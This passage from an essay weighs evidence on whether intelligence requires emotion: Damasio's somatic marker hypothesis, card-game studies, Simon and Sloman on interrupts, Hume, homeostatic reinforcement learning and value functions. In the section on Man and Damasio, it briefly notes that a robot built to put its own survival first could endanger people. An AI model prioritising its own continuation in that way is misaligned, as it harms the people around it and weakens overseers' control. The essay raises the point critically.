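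### Playing with less feedback from the body

If signals from the body guide decisions, people who receive fewer of them should make worse decisions. Several teams have tested this by giving the card game to people with medical conditions that weaken those signals. Dunn and colleagues review the results.

Heims and co-workers studied six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control automatic functions such as sweating and heart rate. Their bodies no longer produced the normal automatic responses, so on Damasio's theory they should have played badly. They played significantly better than healthy people, and the study detected this difference even though real differences are usually hard to detect in such a small group. North and O'Carroll tested people whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck, which blocks most feeling from the body below. They played as well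 as anyone else.

Two other studies are more favourable to the theory. The Iowa team reported, only in a conference abstract, that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals travelling from the body to the brain, did slightly worse than healthy people. Martin and co-workers studied epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a major route from the internal organs to the brain. The patients played once with the stimulator secretly on and once with it off. During the game, they shifted towards the good decks with stimulation and away from them without it. But they did no better overall with stimulation, because they started worse.

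Damasio's supporters can explain the failures by pointing out that the face, the hormones and the vagus nerve can still influence the brain after a spinal injury, as can the muscles in autonomic failure. People who have lived with an injury for years may also have come to rely on the "as if" loop. That second explanation is weaker for autonomic failure. Critchley and co-workers scanned 15 people with the disease and found less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that Damasio thinks help to represent the body. Dunn and colleagues infer that these patients have damage to parts of both the body loop and the "as if" loop.

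Their larger complaint is that no experiment could block both every route from the body to the brain and the brain's imitation of the body at once, so almost any result can be made to fit the theory. Even its supporters accept that evidence for the body's own part in decisions is limited in quantity and quality, according to Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*.

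A more basic question is why the body should be involved at all. A person's palms cannot sweat at the thought of deck A unless some part of the brain has already judged deck A to be dangerous. In 1996 Rolls argued that it would be simpler for that part of the brain to influence the choice directly than to send a signal through the skin and heart and back. Damasio's team had already argued that the bodily system is ancient and works well, and that people need powerful signals to narrow down a complicated choice. That may describe how human decision-making evolved, but it does not show that decisions have to work this way. In 2005 the Iowa laboratory itself modelled play in the card game with a learning algorithm that made no reference to somatic markers.

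In these studies, people with much less feedback from their bodies still did well on the task, which gives some reason to doubt that a machine would need a living body to make good decisions.

### When weaker emotion helps

Shiv and co-workers (2005) found that people with vmPFC damage did better than healthy players in a financial investment game. Dunn and colleagues explain that the patients' decisions depended less on what they had just won or lost. A healthy player who has lost money may become nervous and turn down a good investment that someone less upset by the loss would still make.

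Cautious players do better in the Iowa task, where the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall, but they did worse in the investment game. Other experiments suggest that some of these patients simply have a greater taste for risk. Sanfey and co-workers made four decks with the same average profit, some steady and some erratic. Healthy people strongly preferred the steady decks, as did some of the patients. Other patients mostly chose the erratic decks, which was not a mistake because all the decks were equally profitable.

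The investment result is also hard to reconcile with a common description of how patients play the Iowa game. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Stout which found that patients' choices depend mainly on the most recent outcome rather than on all the outcomes so far. A simple loss of emotion does not obviously explain why the same kind of damage seems to make people too sensitive to the last result in one game and less sensitive to earlier results in another.

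In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues on the Iowa team accepted that people with vmPFC damage make better decisions than others in certain tasks, and that emotions can be disruptive as well as useful. This position is sensible, but much weaker than the claim that good decisions need emotion. The question becomes which decisions emotion improves, and by how much.

### Two hypotheses under one name

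Damasio's theory is hard to test partly because he describes it in two different ways. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (2008), the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti traces the two descriptions to two sides of Elliot, whose behavior Damasio built the theory to explain. Elliot could spend hours comparing the seating plans and menus of restaurants, but he also made reckless decisions.

The somatic-marker hypothesis has two versions, and either could be true without the other. The first, which can be called the any-decision hypothesis, is that people need bodily states, or the brain's imitation of them, to prefer one option to another and so to make any decision. It predicts that people without these states would dither endlessly. The second, the foresight hypothesis, is that bodily states help people take account of long-term results. It predicts that people without them would act readily but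 care only about what happens next.

Colombetti argues that the Iowa task cannot support the foresight hypothesis, despite Bechara and colleagues' description of their patients as having "myopia for the future". A player who cares only about the next card will at first favour decks A and B, because they pay more. After a few heavy penalties, the average result from those decks drops below zero, and the player will switch to C and D. Someone planning for the whole game would do the same. No card brings a delayed loss, as cigarettes or debts do, so the game cannot be used to distinguish shortsighted people from farsighted ones.

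She suggests using tasks in which people choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Dunn and colleagues describe a study by Fellows and Farah that used such a task. People with vmPFC damage discounted delayed rewards no more steeply than others did. They did have a shorter sense of their own future when asked about it, but this went with apathy rather than impulsiveness. Among 32 people dependent on cocaine, those who did worse on the Iowa task also tended to discount the future more. This gives the foresight hypothesis some support, but there is little direct evidence for it in people with vmPFC damage.

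The any-decision hypothesis is no better supported. The patients in the card game kept choosing cards and consistently preferred the wrong decks. People with damage to the amygdala are an even clearer case. They have no skin conductance response before a choice or after a win or loss, yet they too keep choosing, though badly. Colombetti adds that the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute as it stands, because a somatic marker may be a change in the gut, muscles, hormones or heart, or just the brain's representation of such a change. If one of these is missing, another might still be guiding the choice.

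Marsh's argument that a machine without feeling would never act depends on the any-decision hypothesis, or something very like it. The foresight hypothesis would instead suggest a machine that acts without hesitation but makes bad long-term decisions, which is a more ordinary engineering problem and possibly a more dangerous one. The evidence from the card game therefore gives the least support to the version of the theory her argument most relies on. The best support for that version is still a set of anecdotes about one man, Elliot, and his trouble with restaurants and filing systems.

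Colombetti does leave room for a more modest form of Marsh's idea, in which the patients may still have preferences but lack the drive to act on them. Dunn and colleagues also take apathy seriously as an explanation. Patients may not care enough about losing play money to avoid it, which could explain both why they choose badly and why their palms stay dry.

### Sweating and choosing, card by card

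Most of the evidence about healthy people comes from skin conductance, and it is not clear what those responses mean. Decks A and B are bad, but they also involve larger sums of money. In 2002, Tomb and co-workers changed the task so that the good decks had the larger sums. Ten cards from a good deck now won $2,250 and lost $1,500, while ten from a bad deck won $250 and lost $1,000. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but they now sweated more before choosing from them. That suggests the sweating reflects how much money is at stake.

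Damasio's team replied that a marker can be a positive signal as well as a warning, and that players might have felt a warning about the large penalties and overruled it. Either is possible. But if the same increase in sweating can signal either a good option or a bad one, it cannot guide a choice without a further signal to distinguish them, and as of 2004 the team had not identified one. Crone and co-workers found another difficulty when they gave a modified version of the game to 96 students. Only the best third sweated more before bad choices than before good ones. The middle third learned the game without showing this difference.

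Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues think many of these studies also used the wrong statistics. Researchers usually add up each person's good choices, average that person's skin conductance, and see whether people who sweat more play better. A meta-analysis by Simonovic and colleagues (2019) found that they do, with a small to moderate effect. But Damasio's claim is about what happens within one person from one card to the next, while this method compares different people, and those who sweat more may just be paying more attention.

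To test that claim, they used a statistical model that separates a player's usual level of response from the rise or fall before a particular card. In simplified form:

log-odds of choosing a bad deck = b₀ + b₁ × (stage of the game) + b₂ × (player's average response) + b₃ × (this response − player's average response)

If bodily signals warn people away from bad decks, b₃ should be negative. A player who feels a strong warning about deck A and moves to deck C would show a strong bodily response just before a good choice.

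They applied the model to existing data from 49 people who had played the standard game, 4,900 choices in all. A player's average response made no clear difference to their choices. When the response rose above that average early in the game, players were more likely to choose a bad deck, the opposite of what the somatic-marker hypothesis predicts. At the start of the game, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a bad choice by 1.14, which raises a typical player's chance of one from about 55% to about 58%. The effect was statistically significant (p = .030) but small. It also seemed to fade, and was detectable only over roughly the first 30 cards, though the evidence that it changed during the game fell just short of significance (p = .070).

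Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues interpret this as consistent with Damasio. They suggest that early in the game the body registers risk before the player understands it, and that the signal may later become a warning the player can use. Their data fit the first claim, but the second is speculation, because the estimated effect was close to zero by the end of the game. Tomb's explanation fits their result at least as well, since players have reason to be more excited before gambling on a deck with bigger stakes. Dunn and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the original Iowa findings, where the largest responses came just before people chose the bad decks. Taken at face value, this could mean that stronger markers lead to worse choices.

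### What survives

Dunn and colleagues concluded in 2006 that the theory needed more evidence to remain tenable, though nothing had disproved it. Little has changed nearly twenty years later. Latibeaudiere and colleagues think that both emotional and other cognitive processes contribute to how people play the card game. They also think that a simple rule of staying with a deck after a win and switching after a loss predicts play about as well as some more elaborate models.

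The link between certain kinds of brain damage and bad decisions has held up better than Damasio's explanation for it. By 2000 the Iowa laboratory had tested 45 people with frontal damage and 35 with damage elsewhere, and only those with injuries in the regions he had identified did badly. Other laboratories have had less clear-cut results. Clark and co-workers compared 21 people with damage to the right frontal lobe, 20 with damage to the left and 20 healthy people. Damage on the right impaired play severely and damage on the left only slightly, but the areas that mattered extended well beyond the vmPFC. Some of those areas have more to do with attention and working memory than with emotion.

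The finding of a gap between knowing and doing has also held up. Rolls saw it in different patients doing a different task, so it does not depend on the peculiarities of the Iowa decks. Something besides correct reasoning has to turn a judgement into an action, and in humans it depends partly on brain regions that also deal with emotion and reward. This supports the idea that decisions need valuation, but it does not show that the valuation must be felt or come from the body.

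Experiments that change what healthy people believe about their own bodies provide separate evidence that bodily arousal can influence decisions. In work by Dienstbier, which Dunn and colleagues describe, students took a vitamin pill and had an opportunity to cheat. Those told that the pill would make them feel aroused were more likely to cheat, presumably because they blamed the pill for their nerves. In 1999 Batson and co-workers played people stories in which freedom or equality was under threat, and gave them false readings of their physical reactions. When the listeners later had to choose between the two values, they tended to favour the one that had seemed to move them more, although their opinion of which value mattered more in general did not change.

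## Whether a finding about human brains applies to machines

All the evidence so far comes from people, but the necessity claim covers every possible intelligent system. To extend the evidence to all such systems, someone has to identify a job that emotion does in humans, then show that any intelligent system must do that job and that only emotion can do it. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, proposed such a job 27 years before Damasio published *Descartes' Error*.

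### Interrupting a busy mind

The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that human thinking is bound up with feeling and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and pursued a single goal. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, tried to fit emotion and multiple motives into a theory of the mind as an information processor. He assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so they have to pursue their goals in turn.

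Simon thought that having many goals did not in itself require emotion. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can put eating on a waiting list, as a program could. A single goal can also include several conditions, such as eating roast beef that was bought legally and cooked properly, while dressed for dinner. The person does need rules for when to stop working on a goal, and Simon gave four: the goal is achieved, the result is good enough, time has run out, or a set of methods has failed. He called the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but a timer and a list of failed attempts would serve the same purpose. Simon did not count these stopping rules as emotion, and Elliot's afternoon of choosing between filing systems looks like a failure of them.

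A waiting list doesn't work for urgent matters. Someone writing a letter has to notice if the kitchen is on fire, so part of the mind must keep watch while the rest works, and must be able to interrupt the current task. Simon thought three things trigger this interruption: sudden events such as loud noises, bodily needs that are becoming critical, and alarming thoughts or memories. Hunger and thirst, for example, grow the longer a person goes without food or water, and interrupt once they cross a threshold.

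He identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion. It explains why a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, and why the interruptions and the emotion fade with practice. It also explains how emotion can do harm, since repeated interruptions prevent a person from dealing with whatever caused them.

This is a good reason to think that some of what emotion does is unavoidable. Any agent with limited attention, in a world that can damage it, must be able to interrupt what it is doing. But programmers could already provide that ability in 1967. Simon mentioned EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and could interrupt itself to attend to a new syllable. He also regarded bodily arousal as a result of the interruption rather than its cause, citing evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after losing most of the nerve connections that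 produce arousal. He wrote that his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers.

### The horn and the battery

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, has worked on similar mechanisms, which he calls alarms. In *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998), he proposed a design for a human-like agent that combines alarms with planning and self-monitoring. He has also persistently criticized the inference from Damasio's patients.

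Sloman (2009), in *Damasio's Error*, summarizes that inference as follows. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and intelligence, so intelligence requires emotion. He compares this to an argument about a car. If the battery is damaged, the horn will not sound and the engine will not start, but nobody concludes that a car needs a working horn to start, because both depend on the battery. Disconnecting the horn and turning the key would show that the engine can start without it.

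The vmPFC may be like the battery in the car example. It evidently does more than one thing, since damage to it also makes it harder to abandon a learned preference. For an equivalent test, researchers would need to remove emotion and leave the vmPFC intact. The closest case is pure autonomic failure. People with that disease played the card game better than healthy people, although they had lost much of the body's part in emotion rather than emotion itself.

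Sloman acknowledges that Damasio also had a theory of how emotion guides decisions, and that Damasio's conclusion might still be true. But the main evidence for that theory, the patients' lack of anticipatory sweating, is open to the same objection.

The objection does not show that emotion is unnecessary, either. A dead battery stops both the horn and the electric fuel pump, but a car needs the pump, not the horn, to start. A driver who saw only the effects of a dead battery could not tell which of the two the car needed. Similarly, studies of brain damage alone cannot show whether emotion is necessary.

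Sloman also argues that people can settle conflicts between their motives calmly, even coldly, using learned preferences or principles. This argument is less persuasive against Damasio, who allows that markers can work without the person noticing them. Sloman's examples of complicated emotions are harder for Damasio's theory to explain. A person can admire someone's courage while envying his wealth, or grieve for years while bodily states come and go. It is difficult to see how a bodily signal could contain everything involved in such emotions.

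### Picard's case for emotional computers

Sloman criticises several researchers for citing Damasio with approval, including Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory. In a technical report, *Affective Computing*, she argued that neurological studies had shown emotion to be essential to human thought and perception, and that computers with emotional abilities might therefore make better decisions and be better assistants. Her 1997 book had the same title. According to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking About Emotional Machines*, many of its proposed applications involve users' emotions, such as educational software that notices when a student is frustrated. A program could notice frustration without having emotions itself.

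In 2003 Picard answered six criticisms of the field. The paper does not cite Sloman, but one of her answers bears directly on the dispute. The criticism is that computers need not copy human emotion, just as aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and that emotion causes more trouble than it is worth. Picard rejects the second claim, citing evidence from Damasio and others that emotion constantly helps to guide perception, memory and decisions, although people notice it only when it is intense.

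She accepts the part about aeroplanes. She writes that every intelligent living thing we know of has emotion, but that this "does not mean that intelligence requires emotion". Engineers might find something like the wheel, which does some of what legs do but has no exact counterpart in any animal. There might also be alien minds that work without anything like emotion.

Picard and Sloman therefore disagree about what Damasio's patients show, but neither thinks they show that all intelligence needs emotion. Sloman doubts that Damasio has established this even for humans. Picard thinks the human evidence is strong but does not extend it to all machines. If she is right, Damasio could be entirely correct about people and it still would not follow that AI without emotion must fall short.

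The rest of Picard's case is practical. She describes an expensive robot with 61 degrees of freedom that could damage itself by moving in certain ways. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT who worked on it, wanted to give it internal warnings that would steer it away from those movements. Picard compares these warnings to emotions, and they resemble the alarms of Simon and Sloman. But she had expressed serious doubt in her book about machines actually having feelings, and the robot did not need feelings to avoid damaging itself.

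### Hume's argument about preferences

A much older argument that doesn't depend on neuroscience also applies to machines. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can establish that a medicine cures fever, but this won't affect what a sick person does unless the person wants to get well. More reasoning may show that getting well is a means to something else, such as returning to work, but then the person has to want that, and the chain eventually ends in something wanted for its own sake.

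Likewise, a program that could perfectly predict the outcome of each of ten actions would have no basis for choosing among them unless something in it ranked the outcomes. A programmer can supply a ranking, or training can produce one, but it can't be deduced from facts about the world. So an agent would need preferences, or valuation in the sense used here, even if every study of the vmPFC were wrong.

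Hume called these sources of action "passions", but he thought many of them were calm desires, such as kindness to children, that "produce little emotion in the mind". People mistake these desires for reason because they barely feel them. Hume's argument therefore supports the need for preferences but not for felt emotion, so it is less close to Damasio's view than the word "passions" suggests.

In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) thinks that people who say intelligence needs emotion are often just restating Hume. He calls the claim vacuous if "emotion" covers every goal and preference. He calls it false if the word means what people normally mean when they call someone emotional, which is an episode where one part of the mind disrupts another, because such episodes often get in the way of sensible decisions.

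In 1981 Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that made emotional states possible. Many readers took them to mean that robots need emotions. Sloman replies that a state can be a side effect of a necessary mechanism without being necessary itself. For example, a computer that runs several programs at once can freeze when two of them wait for each other, but it does not need to freeze to work.

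If "emotion" just means having preferences, the claim that emotion is necessary is true but nearly useless for forecasting. A chess program ranks positions, so it would count as having emotion, and the claim would give no reason to expect human-level AI later rather than sooner. Marsh's essay gets its force from using "emotion" to mean both preferences and feelings. Hume's truism supports her claim that decisions require wanting, but not her claim that wanting must be felt.

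Hume's point still leaves engineers with the problem of where a generally intelligent system's preferences should come from. A chess program's preferences cover one game, and its designers decided what counts as winning, but a generally intelligent system would need preferences that apply to situations nobody planned for.

### A body that can be harmed

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open "whose goals?" They answer that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. They propose machines that would regulate themselves through equivalents of homeostasis and feeling.

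Such a machine would need to be vulnerable to harm. A metal robot whose owners keep it charged, connected and at the right temperature has no reason to monitor its own condition. Man and Damasio therefore suggest soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and respond before the damage spread. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, quotes their hope that such a robot "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters" instead of following rules written for each emergency. The robot would discover its basic goals and values by trying to survive.

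This is the strongest version of the argument as applied to machines, because it explains why general intelligence in particular might depend on something like emotion. An agent that must stay intact has a standard for judging any situation, including ones its designers never imagined. Man and Damasio also think advanced thought evolved from the need to regulate the body.

But Man and Damasio present their idea as a way to design better machines, and make only tentative claims about what those machines would be like. Self-preservation is also a poor substitute for many human purposes, since a robot whose only goal was to avoid damage might do best by staying somewhere safe and doing nothing. A robot that puts its own survival first could also be dangerous to people. To address this, they propose giving it empathy as well, by linking its feelings to those of others.

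### How a bodily need becomes a reward

Their proposal requires some way to turn the state of a body into preferences between actions. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already worked out the mathematics for animals. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, its ideal value. The animal's "drive" measures how far its variables are from their set points:

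drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of one variable, h₁* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and a meal provides one unit of food. The meal's value then differs greatly between animals in different states.

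| Food shortage | Water shortage | Drive before meal | Drive after meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.85 | 9.06 | 0.79 |

The meal is worth more to a hungrier animal, and it is a punishment for one that has already eaten enough. Thirst also lowers the meal's value. The animal in the last row would get a reward of 4.19 from one unit of water, so it should drink before it eats. The formula sets priorities between needs, as Simon's theory required, without separately representing hunger or thirst as a feeling.

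Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can, provided that it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values, the discounted rewards add up to:

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

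The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the drives that follow, especially the earliest of them. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the drive at the start and at the end. An animal that nearly starved along the way would then do as well as one that ate regularly.

An agent that learns from this reward can also act before a need arises. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature, but animals that receive a signal before each injection gradually learn to counteract the drop. If the signal then comes without the ethanol, their temperature rises above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to counteract the drop in advance, because doing so kept its temperature closer to the set point. Damasio thought healthy card players relied on a bodily signal to anticipate losses, but the simulated agent anticipated the drop by calculation.

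Later researchers differ on how much of the biology a machine needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) recommends using internal variables to shape an AI system's rewards and decisions without reproducing the biological processes behind those variables. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses essentially the same reward formula as Keramati and Gutkin but requires the variables to matter to whether the agent can survive and function. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent in a virtual environment whose "survival" depends on meeting three competing needs. The paper attributes distressing feelings to the agent when it fails, although the reward mathematics does not require this. It also quotes Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who thinks consciousness depends on biology, as accepting that robots could have real but non-biological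 forms of homeostasis.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a machine to have something at stake. A programmer can call any number "energy" and reward a program for keeping it near 50, but the program will run just as well if the number falls to zero. Man and Damasio object to earlier work for this reason, and in 2022 they tested a design meant to avoid the problem.

### The experiment on networks with needs

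Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 80 and 60 units, to recognise handwritten digits. The digits 5 to 9 could raise the network's learning rate, and the digits 0 to 4 could lower it. This rate controls how much the network changes after each example. If it is too low, the network cannot keep up with a changing task, and if it is too high, the network changes too much in response to each new example. The digits therefore affected the network's own ability to learn.

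The procedure works as follows:

1. The network looks at an image and predicts which digit it shows.
2. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the program calculates what "ingesting" that digit would do. A prediction of 5 or more would raise the learning rate by a tenth of its starting value, and a lower prediction would reduce it by the same amount.
3. The program simulates two versions of the network learning from the most recent images, one at the altered rate and one at the current rate.
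4. If the altered rate gives better accuracy, the network adopts it. Otherwise it "rejects" the digit and keeps the current rate.

The starting rate was 0.005, so each step changed it by 0.0005. Ten downward steps from the start would reduce it to zero and stop the network from learning, which is this system's closest equivalent to death.

Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every image of a zero might suddenly count as a nine. The number of swaps ranged from none to 500 per pass through the training images, with 500 meaning one swap every 100 images. They compared the network with one whose rate stayed at 0.005 and one whose rate drifted randomly, and ran each version 20 times. They repeated the comparison with pictures of clothing.

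When the labels never changed, the network with a constant rate was the most accurate. The network with needs was only slightly less accurate at up to about ten swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance (10% with ten digits), while the network with needs kept improving. The network with needs also had the best average accuracy when periods of stable labels alternated with periods of frequent swaps, although its learning rate tended to stay high after the frequent swaps ended. The network whose rate changed randomly gave erratic results, so changing the rate was not enough by itself.

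The result shows that a system that adjusts its own learning to the conditions can cope with change much better than one with a fixed setting. It is less clear whether having needs caused the improvement. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each learning step automatically. They also report no test of a higher constant rate, or of a network that chose its rate by the same trial runs but had no connection between digits and learning. If either had done as well, the needs would have been only a complicated way to tune the learning rate.

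The published procedure also weakens the idea that the network suffers for its mistakes. Man and colleagues write that misidentifying a digit can lead the network to mispredict its effect, but in their pseudocode the effect depends on the network's classification, even when that is wrong. If the network classifies a 2 as a 7, it can raise its learning rate just as if the image had been a 7, and it does so only after a trial run has shown that the higher rate would help. By contrast, to adapt a comparison from Man and colleagues, a person who drinks beer after mistaking it for coffee still gets the effects of beer.

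Even if done perfectly, this experiment could show only that needs are useful, not that every system without them must fail. The network without needs did better in a stable environment, and the one with needs did better only at relearning labels that kept changing. Man and colleagues claim benefits "under certain conditions", and they obtained them without soft materials, a living body or any evidence of feeling. If having something at stake does help a machine adapt, their result suggests that engineers may be able to provide that stake in software.

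## Value functions as a machine counterpart of emotion

For decades, engineers have had a way for machines to mark options as better or worse. In reinforcement learning, a system often learns to estimate how good each situation is. Some AI researchers think this estimate does for a machine part of what emotion does for a person.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning system, or agent, starts in some situation, or state. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and ends up in another state. A robot might get +10 for reaching its charger and −1 for hitting a wall. The agent has to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings in as much reward as possible over the long run.

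The main difficulty is that a choice may have its effects much later. A chess player can lose because of a mistake thirty moves earlier, and the result of the game does not identify the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A value function makes it easier, because it is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation will bring. The agent can begin with every estimate at zero and correct each one by comparing it with what happens next. The comparison gives a prediction error:

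δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- s is the state the agent was in, and s′ is the state it moves to.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates of future reward from those states.
- r is the reward the agent receives on the way.
- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- δ (delta) is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

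The agent then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means "replace with", and α (alpha) is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

Suppose a robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and then to the pantry, where it gets a reward of 10 and the run ends. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. On the first run, moving from the hall to the kitchen produces no error, because there is no reward and both rooms' estimated values are zero. Reaching the pantry produces an error of 10, so the kitchen's value rises to 1. On the second run, moving from the hall to the kitchen produces an error of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the hall's value rises to 0.09. After many runs, the kitchen's value approaches 10 and the hall's approaches 9, which reflects the reward two moves away even though the robot never gets a reward in the hall itself.

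Damasio described the somatic marker in similar terms, as a signal shaped by past outcomes and available before the next one. Brains also appear to compute something like δ. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) cites research showing that neurons that release dopamine encode errors in predicting reward.

### The card game with a number in place of a feeling

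The Iowa gambling task makes a convenient test, because each draw is a complete episode. The player picks a deck, wins or loses money, and no further state follows, so V(s′) is zero and the update becomes:

V(deck) ← V(deck) + 0.1 × (r − V(deck))

Chiu and Lin list the net result of every card, such as −$1,150 for the ninth card of deck B, a $100 win less a $1,250 penalty. With every estimate starting at zero, the rule gives these values for deck B, one of the bad decks, and deck D, one of the good ones:

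| Cards drawn from the deck | Deck B, latest card | Deck B, estimate | Deck D, latest card | Deck D, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$100 | 10.0 | +$50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | +$100 | 19.0 | +$50 | 9.5 |
| 4 | +$100 | 34.4 | +$50 | 17.2 |
| 8 | +$100 | 57.0 | +$50 | 28.5 |
| 9 | −$1,150 | −63.7 | +$50 | 30.6 |
| 10 | +$100 | −47.4 | −$200 | 7.6 |

After eight wins, deck B's estimate is 100 × (1 − 0.9⁸), or about 57. The ninth card produces a prediction error of −1,150 − 57 = −1,207. Adding a tenth of that, about −121, lowers the estimate to about −64.

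A program that always draws from the deck with the highest estimate, and happens to start with B, switches after nine cards because B's estimate has fallen below zero, where the other decks still stand. If it then tries D, it stays there, since D's estimate never falls below zero in the 40 cards that Chiu and Lin list. A program that starts with A switches even sooner, after the fifth card takes A's estimate to −1.2. One that starts with D never tries another deck, so practical systems also make some random choices to explore.

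The program is not given the penalty schedule and never calculates a deck's long-run average. It associates past losses with an option and avoids that option next time. Damasio proposed that the sinking feeling people get before a bad choice serves this function. In this game, the program can tag options with a number, without having a body or feelings. The example does not show how human players do it.

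The estimates can also favor the worse deck. If the program drew 31 cards from each deck, B's estimate would be 19.4 and D's 17.3, because B would have just won ten times in a row. The next card from B loses $1,150. With a smaller α, the program would average over more cards but take longer to learn that a deck had become worse.

The game also gives a score in one currency after every choice, which ordinary life often does not. Elliot, for example, got no score for sorting documents by date rather than by size. A correct estimate is also useful only if it controls the choice. Three of the Iowa patients could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. The program avoids that failure only because a separate rule makes it pick the deck with the highest estimate.

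### Sutskever's argument from a patient

On 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever discussed emotion and value functions with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage "took out his emotional processing". The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever did not name the man, but the story resembles Elliot's, although Sutskever attributed the damage to a stroke or an accident and Elliot had a tumour.

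Sutskever wondered what the case implied about how built-in emotions help make a person a viable agent. Patel suggested that what was missing was almost like a value function, and Sutskever agreed that it should be "some kind of a value function thing". He thought the analogy was imperfect because value functions were not prominent in AI at the time.

He then explained that value functions could let a model learn before it finishes a solution. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training applies that score to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. Likewise, a model with a value function that spends a thousand steps on an unpromising proof could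 learn, as soon as it gives up, that it should not have started down that path.

Patel objected that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had found it hard to learn the value of an unfinished solution, partly because a model may have a wrong idea and later change it. Sutskever replied that this might be difficult but was not beyond deep learning, and that he fully expected value functions to be used.

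He thought evolution had hard-coded emotions to adjust the human value function in some important way. In his view, they still work in a world so different from the one in which they evolved because they are relatively simple, and simple mechanisms tend to be useful in many situations. They sometimes fail. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is abundant. But he thought the human value function was remarkably robust overall, with a few exceptions around addiction. A teenager learning to drive, for example, can sense how badly it is going without waiting for an instructor's verdict.

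Later in the conversation, he said he thought a system without a value function could do everything that one with a value function could, "just more slowly". This concession greatly limits what the argument can support. He regarded AI models' poor ability to generalise as the more fundamental problem. He had also said that a model might acquire something like the missing ingredient from pre-training, though he was not sure. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

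If Sutskever is right that value functions are not strictly necessary, his argument does not support the claim that machines will never reach human level, but it could support the claim that they will reach it later than expected. The length of the delay would depend on the task, because a model that learns only from final results learns only once per attempt. That may be tolerable when an attempt takes a minute, but learning would be very slow when an attempt takes a month.

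*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the patient could have lost all emotion, since it is hard to see how he could then have chosen his socks or managed his money at all. Research supports this doubt, because such patients lose only part of their emotion. Nobody has shown what a person with no emotion would do, so the case is a poor model for a machine that has none.

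The same writer points out that the injury may have damaged thinking as well as emotion. Sloman made much the same objection with his comparison to a car's dead battery, and it is the more serious of the two objections. However, it weakens claims about emotion more than claims about value, because the patient might have lost his ability to rank options through damage unrelated to feeling. In that case, engineers would still have reason to give a machine some way to rank its options, but not to give it emotion.

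The writer also accuses Sutskever of an old prejudice in AI research, that emotions are primitive and thoughts are sophisticated. This seems a little unfair, because Sutskever was praising emotions for being simple. But the writer's examples raise a problem for the analogy, because people distinguish shame from guilt and envy from jealousy, and these feelings seem to differ in more than how bad they are.

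### How language models learn which steps were good

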